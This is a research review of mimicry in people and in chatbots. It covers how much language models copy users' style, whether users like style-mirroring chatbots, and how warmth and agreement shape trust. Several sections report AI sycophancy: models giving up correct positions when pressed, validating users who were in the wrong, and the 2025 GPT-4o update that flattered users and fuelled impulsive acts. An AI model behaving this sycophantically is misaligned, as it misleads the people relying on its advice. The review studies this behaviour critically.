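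In 2016 Kot and Kulesza reported that people liked themselves less and had lower self-esteem after an experimenter copied them while they described photographs. The result was only just significant (p = .036), and with 21 participants in each condition, a difference had to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance.

### Early and late copying

In *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry*, Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues (2026) retested the effect on self-esteem in a larger, preregistered experiment. An experimenter interviewed 204 people online for ten minutes about close relationships and how these affect self-esteem. When copying, she repeated the participant's words and deliberately ended her sentences with the participant's favorite phrases. When not copying, she said only "yes" and "I understand". Participants then rated their self-esteem on a scale from 1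 to 4.

| When the experimenter copied | Participants | Average self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| First five minutes | 51 | 2.77 |
| Never | 50 | 2.60 |
| All ten minutes | 51 | 2.48 |
| Last five minutes | 52 | 2.31 |

Self-esteem was about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower after late copying than after early copying (p = .002 after correction for six comparisons). No other difference was significant after the correction. Neither early nor late copying differed reliably from no copying, so late copying may have lowered self-esteem, early copying may have raised it, or both.

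Hipsz and colleagues regard this as support for the general trend in the 2016 study. But in the comparison closest to that study, between people copied throughout and people never copied, the difference was small and not significant. Before any correction, groups of about 50 would have had nearly a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 2016 study needed. A Bayesian analysis favored no difference by about 3.4 to 1.

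Hipsz and colleagues suggest that the last five minutes matter because people judge a conversation largely by its end, and because prolonged copying may leave them feeling watched or controlled. If so, copying for all ten minutes should have hurt about as much as copying for only the last five. The average for the ten-minute group was a little higher than for the last-five-minutes group, but the difference was well within chance.

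Perhaps the change itself bothered people. Participants in the late group heard "yes" and "I understand" for five minutes, and then heard their own phrases repeated. Copying that begins midway is probably easier to notice than copying from the start, and it breaks the pattern they had come to expect. A chatbot that shifts its style partway through a conversation might have a similar effect. Hipsz and colleagues also acknowledge that the content may have mattered. If people said gloomier things toward the end, late copying would have repeated those.

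The benefits of copying seem less sensitive to timing, at least in the field experiments that Hipsz and colleagues review. In a restaurant, copying customers once made them more likely to tip, whether it came at the beginning or the end of the meal. Cable television technicians received better service ratings after copying customers for only five minutes during an installation. In Swaab and colleagues' online negotiations, however, recruiters did better if they copied early. Tips, service ratings and salary negotiations are too different from self-esteem for these results to support a rule about when to copy.

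Timing is also hard to separate from awareness and expectation, because copying that starts late is both more noticeable and less expected. The only outcome Hipsz and colleagues measured was self-esteem, so nobody knows how many of their participants noticed the copying. A useful comparison would be an interviewer who changes manner halfway through without copying anyone, for instance by switching from "yes" to warm, attentive answers in her own words. The evidence so far suggests that people may react badly to copying that seems excessive, out of character or self-serving. It doesn't establish the usual, broader claim that noticing the copying is enough to turn them against the copier.

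## How much do language models copy their users?

Researchers can measure how much a chatbot copies its users by comparing its replies with the users' messages, without asking anyone how they feel. But any sensible reply will resemble the message to some extent, which makes copying harder to measure.

### Models in place of a human speaker

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written for English learners, removed one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onward, and had language models write replacements. This let them compare each replacement with the original line and with a random line from another conversation.

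One study tested eight Llama and Gemma models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. The pretrained version has only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned version has had further training to answer requests, as a chatbot does. The study compared all sixteen models with human speakers on three sets of conversations, making 48 comparisons. The models reused significantly more of the previous line's words than people did in 79.2% of the comparisons, and matched its length more closely in 62.5%. They matched function words more closely than people did less often, in 10% to 56% of comparisons, depending on the category.

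A closer match does not always mean more copying. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human speaker answers "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?", and a Llama model answers "Do you want them delivered?" The model gets the better score for matching the customer's quantifiers (words such as "some") because neither its reply nor the customer's line contains one.

Eberstadt analyzed the same models' replies to the learners' dialogues. All sixteen models' replies were closer to the previous line in wording and meaning than the human replies were, though part of this may come from staying on topic. Every instruction-tuned model also shared more grammar with the previous line than the human speaker did, as did four of the eight pretrained models. The other four shared about as much as people did.

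A reply can share more grammar with a message because it copies more, or simply because it contains more. Suppose a user writes "The baker fed the starter." Eberstadt's method breaks a sentence into rules, and this one has three: a subject followed by a predicate, "the" followed by a noun, and a verb followed by its object. Here are two possible replies:

- "The dough rose."
- "The dough rose in a warm kitchen, and the baker shaped the loaf."

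The short reply uses two of the user's three rules and no others (the method ignores rules with only one part). The long reply uses all three and four new ones. The long reply therefore has more overlap in total, but the short one takes a larger share of its structure from the user.

Instruction tuning raised the odds that a model would reuse a given rule by 56%, but lowered them by about 40% among replies with the same amount of structure. Instruction-tuned models therefore seem to reuse more rules mainly because they write replies with more structure. With structure held constant, the pretrained models had about two to two and a half times the human odds of reusing a rule. Five of the instruction-tuned models exceeded the human odds by less than that, and three did not detectably exceed them.

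### Real conversations, and whether users copy back

Those models were filling in for someone else, and the researchers capped their replies at 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Blevins later measured convergence in real ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, using up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. These are the English scores:

| Who is converging | Common nouns | Function words |
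|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users toward ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People toward other people | 0.103 to 0.132 | 0.020 to 0.036 |

The 0.442 means that when a user's message contained one of these nouns, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it. In all eight languages, ChatGPT converged toward its users more than they converged toward it. Some of the gap in nouns may come from length, since a long answer has more room to repeat a noun than a one-line follow-up.

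Users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other. It is less clear whether they drift further toward it as a conversation goes on. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) compared function words in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model, and measured how much more each side resembled its own partner than a random one. This extra similarity was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for users. GPT-4o's was highest in its first reply, at 0.171, then settled lower, while the users' grew by about 0.004 per turn.

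That growth came only from pronouns such as "I" and "you", and some of it may not be copying. Chen and colleagues found that people on the phone with strangers also say "I" less as the call goes on. GPT-4o rarely says "I", so users whose speech changes this way will come to resemble it even if they aren't copying it. Blevins found no consistent trend over turns. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who talked to a friendly version of a chatbot wrote almost exactly like those who talked to a blunt version, so any drift toward the chatbot's style is probably slight.

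### Why models copy

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Most documents keep to one style, so text that begins in lower-case slang usually continues that way. A model that has learned this will tend to answer a casual message casually without being told to. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this training causes the copying they measured. Their finding that pretrained models generally copied more than instruction-tuned ones fits this explanation.

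Next, people, or other models used in their place, judge which of the model's answers are better, and developers train it to give similar answers more often. If the judges prefer answers that sound like the user, this training will reward copying. Eberstadt raises that possibility, but neither study isolates the effect of the judges' approval. Instruction tuning reduced several kinds of copying, although it made models repeat more names from the previous line.

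Companies can also ask for copying directly, as OpenAI does when it tells its models to answer "yooooooooo" in kind. A developer can build the same behavior into the training data. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that picks one of 12 reply styles to suit a simulated user and tells a model to write in it. The saved conversations leave out that instruction, so a model trained on them would presumably learn to match users without being told to. In pairwise comparisons of how well replies suited the user, the matched style beat a random style by 60.0 to 39.9. It only tied with replies that had no assigned style, so a badly matched style may hurt a reply more than a well-matched one helps.

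Many chatbots store past chats, or a profile based on them, and add this material to the user's new message. This gives the model more of the user's writing and opinions to match, and it can do so from its first reply.

Pretraining gives language models something like the perception-behavior link in people, and in both cases the copying needs no goal. People are most influenced by a sentence structure they have just heard when it is rare. All sixteen models showed a similar pattern, though rare structures may also be more tied to the topic.

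In people, the link between perceiving an action and performing it makes copying a by-product of perception, whereas pretraining rewards a model for continuing text in a consistent way, so copying is part of the task. A chatbot's copying may also serve to make users like it, as people's copying sometimes does, but the company sets that purpose through training and instructions before the conversation begins.

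### Copying opinions and self-image

Sycophancy has to be measured separately. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A model can reflect a user's flattering self-image by approving of whatever the user did, or it can reflect the user's viewpoint, for example by explaining a policy from the user's political perspective.

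Researchers differ in how they decide when a model's agreement is wrong. Some count how often a model abandons its stance. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), the rate ranged from 5.3% of topics for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the much smaller Mistral-7B, and more capable models generally reversed less often. But results depend heavily on the choice of questions, so a single rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was sycophantic about 1% of the time on one set of questions and over 70% on another.

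Jain and colleagues tested whether giving a model information about the user makes it more sycophantic. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Without information about the user, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

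Adding a profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The chats themselves had much smaller effects on the first three models: 12, 2 and 4 points. However, the profile came with a prompt to personalize the answer, which may explain part of its effect. Political explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

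In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the added material's length from the effect of its content. They gave 14 models questions from invented users and counted how often a model endorsed a claim it should have challenged.

| What the model saw before the question | Change in wrongful agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
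| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long chat containing personal material | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long chat about math, science and code | −1.45 |
| The user's profile, then the long technical chat | +2.42 |

Long context alone does not increase sycophancy, but personal content does, most of all when it appears in a short profile just before the question. The profile increased sycophancy in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers tailored each question to a particular user's persona to elicit sycophancy, so these figures show how susceptible models are, not how often real users encounter it.

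A profile might work by letting the model guess that the user wants validation, but that guess is not enough by itself to make replies sycophantic. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model on documents describing chatbot users as exploitative. The model became more likely to assume that users wanted validation, yet its replies were less sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update and what has changed since

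The best-known case of training a model on user approval going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but ordinary users had rated it well in trials against the old version. OpenAI released the model partly because of this approval, although the same kind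 of approval had distorted its training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that people simply prefer flattery. In three large collections of human choices between answers, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but most often the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

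But training can amplify a small bias. The same team trained a small Llama model using an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and compared it with versions whose judge rewarded the opposite. The gap in wrongful agreement grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. The team chose these values because they were likely to produce this result, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how much it affects commercial chatbots.

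After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Newer models still often agree with users who press them. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. A model failed a conversation if any of its replies was even mildly sycophantic. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers also tested four of the models with a system prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth.

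| Model | Failures with the ordinary prompt | Failures with the accuracy-and-warmth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, and when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, they kept that one. This makes the test harder for every model and is especially unfair to DeepSeek's. They also tuned the second prompt to their own scoring rules.

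A prompt that asked only for accuracy cut Gemini's failures further, to 7.4%, but made its replies colder. In a separate set of conversations, its rate of ignoring or misrepresenting what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

In these conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, whereas GPT-4o matched users' style most strongly in its first reply. The simulated users were designed to keep pressing, which explains some of the difference. Still, testing only a model's first reply would detect most of the style matching but miss most of the sycophancy.

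Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. The 2025 update was an extreme case of a tendency that current models still have.

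## Do people like or trust a chatbot more when it copies their style?

Language models copy their users to some extent even without instructions, so researchers cannot easily build a chatbot that does no copying. Experiments on style mirroring therefore tend to compare an ordinary chatbot with one that has extra instructions or software for matching the user. This comparison is closer to the later mimicry studies, in which the partner who didn't mimic moved naturally and mimicry had little advantage, than to the early studies with motionless confederates.

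### The Adaptation Paradox

The most direct test with a large language model is Brandt and Wang's experiment, in which 162 participants had ten-minute chats with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For about half of them, the chatbot had a single style instruction, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, software adjusted the style before every reply. It counted pronouns, articles, prepositions and other function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response," which the model received along with its usual prompt. Participants did not know which version they had.

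Brandt and Wang also varied the chatbot's picture. A third of the participants saw no picture, a third picked one of seven animals, and a third described a picture for an image generator to draw, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses". The effect of style did not differ significantly between these groups.

People preferred the fixed style to the adapting one, contrary to the preregistered prediction. They were more satisfied with the fixed style and found it more humanlike and more personal. They even rated it as more adaptive (4.14 out of 5) than the version that actually adapted (3.74, p = .003). Brandt and Wang call this the "Adaptation Paradox".

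| Outcome | p-value for fixed against adapting style |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | .009 |
| Seeming humanlike | .022 |
| Seeming personalized | .046 |
| Trust | .056 |
| Engagement | .072 |
| Rapport | .093 |
| Sense of someone being there | .151 |

The gap in satisfaction was roughly 0.4 standard deviations. But Brandt and Wang corrected one of their exploratory analyses for multiple tests, and the same correction would leave none of these seven differences significant. The correction may be too strict here, because someone who enjoys a chat will probably give higher ratings on several of these questions. Still, the evidence that people preferred the fixed style is only moderately strong.

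Trust and rapport did not differ significantly between the styles. With about 81 people per style, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of adapting on either.

### A steady style against a shifting one

Brandt and Wang think the adapting chatbot seemed incoherent. If its manner changes from one reply to the next, users may see the changes as random and find it hard to form a picture of who they are talking to. This explanation fits the idea that people like predictable partners. Brandt and Wang acknowledge that they did not test this hypothesis directly. Their questionnaire asked whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style, but they report no result for that question.

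*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) examined warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy in a study of 115 people and more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth significantly affected trust. The paper suggests that trust depends less on warmth than on perceived coherence, but coherence is again an interpretation of the results.

A more basic problem is that the two versions of Kagami matched their users about equally well, as their average language style matching (LSM) scores did not differ significantly. The fixed version's score fell as the conversation went on, while the adapting version's held steadier. If the averages were about the same, the fixed version probably matched its users slightly better at the beginning, when they were forming first impressions.

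The experiment therefore roughly compared a steady, friendly style with one that kept changing, rather than mimicry with no mimicry.

The adapting version also copied users crudely. A user's rate of pronouns and articles doesn't show whether their casual style involves lower case, slang or short sentences, so telling a model to be "casual" doesn't specify which of these to copy. Counting over five messages at a time should have smoothed out the changes, but a small shift in the counts might still have switched the instruction from "casual" to "formal".

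The answers may also have been worse. Kagami ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model even by 2025 standards, and the satisfaction score included questions about whether its responses were good and helpful. If following extra instructions made the answers vaguer, satisfaction would fall even among people who didn't mind the changes in style. A more capable model might copy style more smoothly, with less loss of answer quality.

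### Older chatbots that matched their users

Some earlier studies provide weaker evidence that style matching works than their reputation suggests. They also used systems much simpler than today's chatbots.

Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, had 30 people talk to a voice assistant for about 18 minutes. For half of them, the assistant followed changes in the speaker's pace, pitch and loudness. It also generated ten possible replies at a time and favored those closest to the speaker's use of pronouns, repetition and sentence length. Matching made no significant difference to trust (p = .22) or to ratings of the interaction (p = .84).

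The positive result comes from a subgroup. Hoegen and colleagues divided participants into "high involvement" speakers, who talk fast and often overlap with others, and "high consideration" speakers, who pause more and leave others more room to speak. The nine high-consideration speakers who had the matching assistant rated its trustworthiness at 4.56 on average, while the five who had the ordinary assistant rated it at 3.60 (p = .027). High-involvement speakers rated the two assistants about the same. But the high-consideration groups were small, and the test of whether matching affected the two kinds of speaker differently was not significant (p = .079).

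*Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (2019) describes both this study and another 30-person study, in which the assistant had an animated face. With 15 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

The best-known result for a text chatbot comes from *Talk to Me on My Level* (Spillner and Wenig, 2021). In the study, 75 people each chose a film using one of three versions of Konrad, a chatbot that answered questions about films at an imaginary cinema. The first version gave stock answers. The second replaced terms in those answers with the user's own, so someone who asked about the "story" got an answer about the "story" rather than the "plot". The third also built its answer from the user's question and copied some informal features, such as emoji and punctuation.

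On a scale from 0 to 100, users rated mental workload at 45.6 with the stock answers, 37.0 with the swapped words and 34.4 with the fuller copying. Only the difference between the stock answers and the fuller copying was significant. Frustration was lower with the swapped words than with the stock answers (36.2 against 54.6), and engagement was higher.

However, users of the three versions had similar opinions of Konrad, including how friendly, polite and natural it was. Copying seems to have made the chatbot easier to use without making it more likable. Like a waitress repeating an order, a chatbot that reuses the customer's word shows that it has understood. Users must have welcomed that from a chatbot that failed on more than a fifth of questions. Spillner and Wenig also note that engagement may have risen because the answers were more varied or less formal than the stock ones.

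### Matching or warmth?

Experiments from 2026 add little support for matching. In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, participants held six short debates with GPT-4o-mini chatbots. In three debates the chatbot tried to write like the participant, aiming for a language style matching (LSM) score of 0.80, and in the other three it aimed for 0.25. Participants reported more trust in the chatbot that matched them, but the difference was not significant. The participants were mostly students and the researcher's acquaintances.

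Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. To make the mismatched chatbot sound natural, McMahon had it speak as an unemotional analyst or a formal policy advisor, and people may trust such characters less whatever their own style. The experiment also had no ordinary chatbot for comparison. The thesis cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, in which a negotiation chatbot that reused people's words had no significant effect on satisfaction or perceived trustworthiness.

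A chatbot could also resemble its user from the start, without copying them. In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) built virtual agents from the voices of people with known personalities. Users liked extraverted agents more, but their view of an agent did not differ significantly when its personality matched their own. This is weak evidence against the idea that people warm to software because it seems like them, though personality in a voice is different from writing style.

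Some styles may please more people than others. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight fixed chatbot personalities and found no significant overall difference in trust (p = .06). In an analysis of the individual traits that made up those personalities, a pessimistic attitude lowered trust by 0.22 points compared with an optimistic one. This effect is small and has nothing to do with the user's own style.

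*Mind the Style* has better evidence on warmth. It had 312 Americans find an embassy on a map with directions from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. One version was warm and encouraging, the other was brief and businesslike, and neither adapted its style to the user. Satisfaction with the conversation, on a scale from 19 to 133, averaged 101.9 with the warm version and 95.9 with the brief one. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, almost as large as the gap in satisfaction between Kagami's two styles. Style made no significant difference to how natural or helpful users found the chatbot.

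Users of the friendly version were also more likely to find the embassy (76%, compared with 62% for the direct version). But the friendly version repeated its directions when users seemed confused, so its tone may not be what helped them. Another 158 people followed written steps without a chatbot, and they succeeded more often than either group.

If most people like a warm chatbot, mirroring has a drawback that experiments on mimicry between people rarely reveal. A chatbot that mirrors a curt user becomes curt, and many curt users may still prefer a friendly reply. Hoegen and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which a bad answer annoys the user, the chatbot matches the annoyed tone, and this annoys the user further. Kagami's fixed version was instructed to be friendly, whereas the adapting version based its style on the user's. Some of the fixed version's advantage may therefore have come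 from its warmth, apart from any benefit of consistency.

None of these experiments was a fair test of mirroring, which would keep warmth the same in both versions and vary only features that convey little emotion, such as sentence length, vocabulary and capitalization.

### What users say about it

Ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot may also be a poor guide to how people feel about one they use every day. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diary entries, interviews and 75 chat transcripts from 24 people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week.

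In the transcripts of ten participants, the chatbot used names, words or a manner that the participant liked. It called one person "mate" and another "brother". When someone began a message with "lol thank you" in parentheses, the chatbot also replied in parentheses and began with "LOL". But the chatbots did not match the length of their users' messages. They averaged 266 words per message and the users 38, and some participants complained that the replies were too long.

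Participants often explained their trust in a chatbot by talking about their own influence over it. Seventeen described learning to shape its replies by giving it feedback, background or instructions. One liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". But another said that when ChatGPT tries to be casual, it feels like "your dad trying to use Gen Z slang".

That remark suggests a problem other than inconsistency. Slang reflects things about the person using it, such as their age and friends, so a chatbot that borrows it may seem to be pretending. Even the same "lol" can sound wrong depending on who types it. Jain and colleagues mention an earlier study in which many participants found personalized language models creepy, invasive or uncanny, so this kind of discomfort is not limited to one person.

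Volpato and colleagues are wary of the trust their participants described. They suggest that customizing a chatbot can make it feel familiar, and that people may mistake this familiarity for trust without considering whether they should rely on the chatbot. Undue trust could develop this way.

The study cannot show that matched language has this effect. All 24 participants were regular users, so anyone put off by their chatbot's manner had probably stopped using it already. The chatbots also complimented 16 of them and told 15 that their feelings were normal or understandable, and either behavior could create closeness without mirroring. The interviews are more useful as a sign that the short experiments leave out the months people spend adjusting a chatbot to suit them.

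### Hidden copying and chosen styles

A chatbot can adapt its style without telling the user, as Kagami did, or it can let the user choose. If the user chooses, there is no hidden copying to discover and resent. The chosen style may also be nothing like the user's own; for example, a person who types in lower case may still want a formal answer about taxes.

Vanderlyn and Vu (2025), in *It's What You Say and How You Say It*, let 66 people choose how formal a chatbot should be. They showed each person the same message written in four styles and asked which suited a chatbot that answers questions about business travel. The chatbot then used the chosen style for three conversations. The four styles were chosen by 12, 10, 20 and 24 people.

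There were three kinds of chatbot, none of which wrote its answers with a large language model during the conversation. Vanderlyn and Vu compared them with the same chatbots in an earlier study, where everyone got one standard style. These are the shares of conversations in which users reached the information they needed:

| Kind of chatbot | Standard style | Chosen style |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a fixed series of questions | 44% | 55% |
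| Answered each question at once | 57% | 63% |
| Decided whether to ask or answer | 77% | 89% |

Across the three kinds, the improvement was statistically significant. Users also rated the answers more highly, and fewer of them named something they disliked.

This is encouraging for chosen styles, but it does not show that the choice itself helped. The two groups of users took part in different studies, so they were not randomly assigned to have a choice or not. Vanderlyn and Vu also used a language model to rewrite the chatbots' messages in new styles and then edited them by hand, which may have made the messages clearer. A better design would give some people the style they picked and others a style that someone else had picked, and compare both with the standard style.

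In their pilot study, thirty people rated how formal a travel chatbot should be, from "very formal" to "very casual", and then picked the most suitable of four sample messages. The two answers did not correlate well, apparently because people mean different things by "formal" and "casual". A setting for chatbot style should therefore work better as a menu of examples than as a slider with those labels. For the same reason, software that turns word counts into the instruction "be casual" might miss what a user wants.

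Brandt and Wang argue that their experiment favors visible control over hidden mimicry. People who described a picture for their chatbot reported more rapport than those who picked one of the seven ready-made animals (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5, p = .013). But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so creating a picture may have increased rapport, or the ready-made animals may have reduced it. Picking an animal is also a form of user control, and nobody in the experiment could choose the chatbot's writing style.

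Their advice to designers is still sensible. They recommend limiting how far the style can shift, spreading changes over several replies, showing users that the chatbot is adapting and letting them turn the adaptation off. No experiment seems to have compared the same style changes with and without such a notice, or compared hidden copying with a style the user picked.

### Has anyone reproduced the effect on liking?

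Nobody seems to have shown that people like or trust a language-model chatbot more because it copies how they write. In the best experiment, people preferred the fixed style, and the one reported gain in trust was not significant. Copying made one older chatbot less tiring to use and made another more trusted, but only by a handful of considerate speakers.

These results conflict with the human evidence less than they seem to. The larger recent studies suggest that people like a partner who mimics them only about 0.2 standard deviations more than one who behaves normally, if at all. Detecting an effect that small takes about 390 people per group, nearly five times as many as Brandt and Wang had for each style. All of the chatbot studies could easily have missed a small benefit from skillful copying.

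The results also call for caution because the experiments on style mirroring used GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini or older software, and none seems to have used a model as capable as those available in late 2026. Newer models may be better at matching a user's rhythm without copying the slang that gives the imitation away. For now, the evidence that users like a friendly chatbot is stronger than the evidence that they like one that writes as they do.

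## Does a mirroring chatbot change what users believe and decide?

Users' opinions of a chatbot may not predict whether they follow its advice. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, 360 people spent three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. They trusted the pessimistic chatbots slightly less than the optimistic ones but gave them slightly more, though the difference in giving was tiny and borderline significant (p = .05). Participants gave about €0.97 more for each extra point of trust they reported, but trusting people may be more generous anyway. Researchers studying whether mirroring influences users therefore have to measure what users accept and do, as well as how they feel.

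### When is extra trust undue?

Trust is undue when it rises without a matching rise in reliability. Researchers could test for this by giving two groups the same answers, some right and some wrong. One group would read them in their own style and the other in a neutral style, and researchers would count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. If mirroring leads people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, it has helped them, perhaps because familiar words are easier to follow. If they also accept more wrong answers, some of the added trust is undue.

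In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions about baking, 80 of them correctly. Users who get neutral replies accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Mirroring raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

| | Neutral style | Mirrored style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 74 |

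Users have become more willing to believe whatever the chatbot tells them, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is 30 points with or without mirroring. The extra trust is undue because the chatbot is no more reliable than before. But users also make more correct decisions, because most of the answers were right to begin with, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would count this as an improvement.

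Whether users are better off depends on what the mistakes cost. If a share *r* of the answers is right, an equal rise in acceptance harms users when

$$\frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong answer}}{\text{benefit of accepting a right answer}} > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 4. The harm from a flat loaf is probably below that, but the harm from a wrong dose of medicine could be far above it. If the chatbot is right only half the time, the threshold falls to 1.

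### Warm wording and persuasive explanations

A real experiment on warmth produced much the same pattern. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which non-primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three of each person's questions correctly and three incorrectly. For the mirror question, the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and the incorrect one was Asian elephants. Some participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

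Warm wording roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = .030), which would raise agreement from 40% to 57%, for example. It also nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with a right one (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasize the first result because only that one is significant, but the two estimates are almost the same size. The experiment therefore suggests that warmth makes people more likely to agree in general, with no sign of a stronger effect for wrong answers. Even the general effect is uncertain, because it was not significant across all answers combined (p = .077).

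Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for explanations rather than warmth. The 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none (p = .03), but their decisions were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance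 on right ones.

The predictions were right roughly 70% of the time, so accuracy should have improved a little if reliance on right and wrong predictions had risen equally. Either reliance on the wrong predictions rose more, or the improvement was too small to detect. More persuasive language did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to drop back when the explanations were extremely persuasive.

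Both experiments changed the wording of the answers but kept their accuracy fixed. Training a model to write differently can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad.

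Undue trust does much more harm if the mirroring chatbot is also less accurate. Suppose the mirroring chatbot in the baking example gets only 70 answers right, while users accept its answers at the same higher rates as before. They would then accept 56 right answers, as many as they did from the neutral chatbot, but 15 wrong ones instead of 8. Nobody seems to have tested whether training a model to mirror its users' style reduces its accuracy.

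### Advice that takes the user's side

The effects of sycophancy on users' judgment are better established. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how people who got the supportive replies differed from the rest, on scales from 1 to 7.

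| | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who got the unsupportive replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the supportive ones.

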